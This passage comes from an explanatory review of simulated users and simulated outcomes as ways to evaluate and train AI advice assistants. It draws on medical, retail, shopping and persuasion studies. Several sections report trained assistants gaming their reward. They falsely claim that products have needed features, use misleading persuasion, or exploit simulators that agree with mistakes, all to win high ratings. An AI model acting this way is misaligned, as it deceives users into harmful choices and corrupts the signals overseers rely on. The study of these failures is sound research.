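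The simulation also poorly predicted which cases people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of assistant and medical problem, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one problem than on another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real results. Subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated results would therefore not have made them accurate.

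Much of the gap came from steps that a judge who sees only the advice would miss. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the assistant needed. Assistants mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but about half of those suggestions were missing from the person's final answer. A tenant could similarly lose the benefit of good advice by forgetting to mention a legal limit on rent increases or by offering the landlord a 12-month lease instead of an 18-month one.

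Test scores predicted outcomes no better. The assistants usually passed multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while real users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Correct answers can therefore fail to produce good outcomes even when success doesn't depend on a landlord or a market.

Bean and colleagues did not vary the assistants' style, so their study does not show whether tone contributed to the over-prediction. They mention two participants who seemed to have based their decisions on treating the assistant as a person, one of whom explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". This is slight evidence that tone can affect whether people follow medical advice, but it does not show that the simulated patients responded to tone differently from real people. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may play patients more realistically.

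### When simulated users fail differently

In the retail tasks of *Lost in Simulation*, software agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people on moderately difficult tasks, and less often on the hardest. These differences largely cancel out in the average. Across six levels of difficulty, agents succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with people in the United States, so the simulations over-predicted success by only about 5 points overall. The typical gap at a single level, ignoring direction, was 15.1 points.

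Part of that gap may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks, which was by success in five simulated runs. A task that failed all five times may have done so partly by chance, and would then look easier in any new test. This would make the simulation seem to underestimate success on hard tasks and overestimate it on easy ones, even if simulated and real customers behaved identically. The sorting is less likely to explain why the gap varied with who the real customers were. *Lost in Simulation* reports a typical gap of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

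Conversations with simulated and real customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. With real customers, the customer alone was at fault in 62% of the failures and the agent alone in 24%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40% and 49%. People misunderstand instructions or carry out only part of them, as the medical participants did. A judge that assumes a careful, cooperative user will tend to miss these failures, however well it assesses the advice.

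The success rate also depended on which model played the customer. With the same agent, it was 67.0% on the full set of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A success rate predicted from one simulation may therefore partly depend on the model that plays the user.

The simulated customers were more polite than real ones, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages compared with 20%. When the researchers told them to be less polite, the gap between simulated and real results narrowed for the groups where it had been largest. This instruction changed the customers' manner, not the adviser's. It may also have changed what the customers asked for or how readily they accepted an answer, so politeness itself may not have caused the difference.

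## Training assistants on simulated outcomes

Developers can also use predicted outcomes as a reward, so errors in the predictions change how the assistant behaves. If simulated users succeed too easily, an assistant trained on their success may learn to give advice that works only for them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), nevertheless found that a shopping assistant gave better advice when its training ratings came after a simulated outcome instead of before it.

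### Rating before and after the result

Customers who rate a shopping assistant at the end of a chat are giving foresight feedback. Their rating depends partly on how they expect the purchase to turn out, which the assistant has just influenced. The assistant can earn a high rating by helping them choose well or by making them too hopeful. With hindsight feedback, customers rate the assistant after they find out whether the item does what they need.

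Real hindsight takes time to collect, and somebody has to live with the bad advice. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the result. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s,z)]$$

where U is how well things turn out for the user, s is the relevant facts, such as a television's features, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U depends on z in both expressions because the conversation affects what the user does. In the first, the facts come from b(z), the user's own beliefs, which the assistant can distort. In the second, they come from w, the simulator's beliefs. If the simulator never reads the conversation, its mistakes about a product stay the same whatever the assistant writes, so the assistant can't improve the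 simulated result by exaggerating.

### From the chat to the reward

In the main experiment, each scenario has three products with a price and eight features. The assistant sees the full table, though some entries are marked as unspecified. The customer, played by Llama 3.1 70B, needs one particular feature and sees at most the prices. Training then has five steps:

1. The customer talks to the assistants of two online stores.
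2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The simulator reveals whether the purchase has the required feature.
4. The customer chooses the store with the more satisfactory service.
5. The researchers train the assistant on 10,000 of these choices.

Foresight training leaves out the third step. In partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the product they bought, while in oracle hindsight they learn all the facts. A language model made the choices in every version, so the foresight version also tests a language-model judge that has to assess advice without the facts.

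### A television that may not play 3D films

Liang and colleagues measure the real value of the advice with a utility score:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the purchase lacks the required feature} \\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if it has the feature} \end{cases}$$

Here p is the price paid and p_min is the lowest price of any option with the feature. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television that plays 3D films. Options A and B play them and cost $1,807 and $1,475. Option C costs $953, but the table doesn't show whether it plays them.

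The assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that all three options play 3D films, and the customer bought C. If the claim were true, C would be the cheapest suitable option and have a utility of 1. A customer who was 95% sure of the claim would therefore have an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. If C can't play 3D films, the real utility is −1. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that C's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended B, which has a utility of 1. Buying A would have had a utility of 1,475/1,807, or about 0.82.

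### High ratings and bad purchases

The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers rescaled the satisfaction ratings from a five-point scale to a range of −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
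| Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. Hindsight training raised the average only modestly above 0, which is what an assistant would score by talking everyone out of buying. Some scenarios have no suitable product, so even a perfect adviser could not average 1.

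The smaller simulator was less accurate but still produced most of the improvement. This supports the claim that a simulator can be useful without being very accurate, at least when its task is to report whether a product has a feature.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined the false claims made by assistants trained on immediate feedback. When the table showed that the cheapest product lacked the required feature, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't specify the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggested that it had become less likely to report the facts, rather than more confused about them.

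*Machine Bullshit* also estimates how much different kinds of misleading language reduced utility. After training on immediate feedback, true statements chosen to mislead were associated with a drop of 0.89, and claims without evidence with a drop of 0.53. Empty rhetoric, meaning fluent language with no substance, became more common with training but was not associated with any drop. Most of the harm therefore came from the substance of the advice, meaning what the assistant claimed or left out. The experiments are good evidence that hindsight discourages false claims, but they do not test whether it removes the reward for an assertive tone when the claims stay the same.

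No one appears to have published an independent replication. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the assistant in Wen and colleagues' experiment often lacked the information it needed. That flaw is less of a concern here because the shopping assistant can read the table.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped with one of the assistants in one of ten scenarios, and gave one rating before learning whether the purchase met the requirement and another afterward. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The regret rate is how often they regretted their decision.

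| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned the outcome, so the ratings they gave beforehand did not show which assistant gave better advice. This finding agrees with the simulations and does not depend on a language model's opinion.

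The 100 people per assistant responded to replies written in advance for only ten scenarios. The published significance tests treat all 200 people as independent, which overstates how certain the result is for new scenarios. Still, the assistant trained with hindsight did better consistently across the ten scenarios.

In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same store as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. A model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching all ten. Simulated customers also react differently to sales pressure than people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared them with real customers in 2,790 sales conversations and found that 75% of the simulated customers were still deliberating after a pitch, against 45% of the real ones.

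### What the theorem limits

A simulation has to stop at some point, and the main theorem in *RLHS* limits the error from ignoring everything that happens later. When a rater compares two pieces of advice, this error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

N is the number of future steps the rater sees, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. r̄ and r̲ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. The bound adds up the largest possible difference in reward at every step after the simulation ends, counting later steps for less. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With a long enough simulation, the rater's choices become as good as if they had seen the entire future.

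The theorem assumes that the steps the rater sees are correct. If the simulator overestimates the tenant's chance of success by five points after an assertive reply, simulating another year won't remove the error. The tenant will have the landlord's answer within two months, so the main problem in this case is predicting that answer wrongly, and stopping the simulation too early is a minor one.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, include this missing error. They train software agents to enter data-science competitions, using a language model to predict how well each program will score. They write the predicted score as

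$$\hat r = r + b + \xi$$

where r is the true score, b a systematic bias and ξ random noise. Their bound on how far the trained agent falls short of the best possible one includes a term proportional to B², where B is the largest bias. That term does not shrink with more training. As an upper limit, it does not prove that every biased simulator causes a loss of this size.

A bias that adds the same amount to every attempt does no harm, because the training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group. In the formula from the previous section, α, the judge's over-prediction for every reply, therefore cancels out, but β, the extra for an assertive tone, remains. In that section's example, the judge predicts 60% after the plain reply and 65% after the assertive one, so the assertive reply scores 2.5 percentage points above their average and the plain one 2.5 below. The assistant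 learns to be assertive even though both replies lead to the same result.

### Where the wording still has an influence

Hiding the conversation from the simulator protects only the third of the five training steps. The rater in *RLHS* still sees both full conversations when choosing the more satisfactory store. If both purchases turn out equally well, a rater who likes polished or assertive language can prefer the store that used it. Researchers could avoid this by using the utility score as the reward, or by showing the rater only the purchase and its result.

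Partial hindsight can also fail to reveal what the assistant left out. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight presented A as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and would then have learned, correctly, that it had adjustable racks. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but the feedback didn't show that the customer could have saved $180. Similarly, a tenant who gets a 5% rent increase after following advice would never learn that the landlord would have accepted 3%.

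### Advice without a table of facts

In all three *RLHS* settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses), the simulator can check the result against a table of facts. After training only on shopping, the assistant also did somewhat better on general tests of truthfulness, which have known answers too. Its average accuracy on one set of hallucination tests was 0.50, against 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback. There is no table of facts for the landlord's decision, so the reply's tone may affect a simulator that reads it.

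El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on the choices of simulated people who read persuasive text. Customers chose between two sales pitches, voters between campaign messages, and social media users between posts. The simulation ended with the choice, so this was a form of foresight feedback. Misleading or harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons across the two models, Qwen and Llama. Some increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of sales pitches with false product claims rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for one trained version of Llama.

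People preferred that Llama version's sales pitches to the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the persuasiveness it learned from simulated customers carried over to real ones. The experiment could not show whether the customers would have been happy with what they bought.

Other training methods reward an assistant for how a simulated user reacts. *RLVER* (2025) trains an assistant to give supportive replies, using a simulated user's emotion scores as the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that assistants did better when the rewards came from the simulated user rather than a separate judge. Both methods reward what happens within the conversation, so an assistant could earn a high score for advice that later fails.

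An assistant can also learn the weaknesses of a particular simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that training can exploit a simulated user's tendency to agree with mistakes. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards than one trained with a more varied user, but the second agent eventually overtook the first when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user.

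### Three designs for the tenant

A developer could train an assistant on the tenant's results by showing the simulator the whole reply, showing it only the recommended action, or waiting for the landlord's answer. No published experiment appears to have compared these methods on advice that differs only in style, so the table lists their expected strengths and weaknesses.

| Source of the result | Can tone distort the result? | Main weakness |
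|---|---|---|
| Simulator reads the full reply | Yes | Rewards advice that sounds likely to work |
| Simulator sees only the action | No, if the summary is neutral | Can still misjudge the action |
| Landlord's real answer | No, once the tenant sends the offer | Slow, noisy and costly to collect |

The second design reduces all four replies to the same sentence, "The tenant offers an 18-month lease for a 5% increase, in writing, this week." A simulator that sees only this sentence has no basis for favouring one reply. But the model that writes the summary may preserve a reply's hedging, for example by turning "perhaps offer" into "considers offering". Developers could check for this by comparing the summaries of all four replies. The summary should also keep any argument that the tenant could pass on to the landlord, since it might affect the landlord's answer.

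Even when the text is hidden, the simulator can be wrong about the action, and that error can still reward an assertive tone through uptake. In the earlier example of poor advice, the chance of success was 40% with the offer and 50% without it, and an assertive tone raised uptake from 50% to 80%. If the simulator wrongly puts the chance with the offer at 60%, the assertive version scores higher because more people take the advice.

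| Reply | Uptake | Predicted success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55% | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 45% |
| Assertive | 80% | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58% | 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42% |

The assertive reply makes tenants worse off but earns the assistant a higher reward, even though the simulator's input doesn't include the reply's tone. A general over-prediction cancels out only when every version of the advice leads to the same action equally often.

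### Using real outcomes

*Future-as-Label* (2026) argues for training forecasters on real outcomes. A judge that rereads the text a forecaster saw can repeat the forecaster's mistakes, while a later event provides new evidence. The method uses past events and hides everything published after the prediction date, so developers don't have to wait for results. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead stores each prediction and adds the reward once the outcome is known. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

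Advice is harder to learn from than forecasts because it can change the outcome. A record of a tenant who offered a longer lease does not show what would have happened if the tenant had instead sent the landlord a list of cheaper flats. Such records may be more useful for training the simulator than for rewarding the assistant directly.

Single outcomes are also noisy. An experiment would need about 1,600 tenants in each group to detect a difference between advice that works 50% of the time and advice that works 55% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless argue that assistants for personal advice should have an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. They propose asking willing users about regret or progress days or weeks later, at first only to evaluate the assistant. They accept that these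 answers can be sparse, biased and sensitive, but point out that the usual signals, such as engagement, also affect people's lives and get less scrutiny.

Foresight may also be safer, because an assistant trained on distant outcomes might find a harmful strategy that its overseers don't understand. *MONA* (2025) therefore rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of its future benefit, without training on what happens later. This limits multi-step strategies for exploiting the reward, but surface cues in each piece of advice could still affect a language-model overseer's estimates.

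Yang and colleagues combine the two sources, checking about a tenth of their simulated results against real ones. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile for agents of two sizes in competitions they had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Smaller agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Simulated results only | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Simulated and real results, uncorrected | 13.5 | 16.8 |
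| Simulated and real results, corrected | 16.4 | 21.6 |
| Real results only | 15.2 | 18.8 |

The improvement came from using real results to correct the simulator's scores and giving the more reliable results more weight. Simply mixing in real results helped little. The corrected version took less than a third of the computing time needed to train on real results alone.

The correction would not remove a bias towards assertive advice, because it adjusts each prediction by its score alone and never reverses the order of two predictions. Suppose again that α is 10 points and β is 5, and that plain and assertive replies are equally common at every level of quality. Among replies with a predicted success rate of 65%, the plain ones actually succeed 55% of the time and the assertive ones 50%, so the correction changes 65% to 52.5%. It likewise changes 60% to 47.5%. If advice works half the time,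 the prediction is 60% for a plain version and 65% for an assertive one, so the two are still five points apart after the correction. Fitting a separate correction for each style would bring both to 50%, but developers would need real outcomes for both styles.
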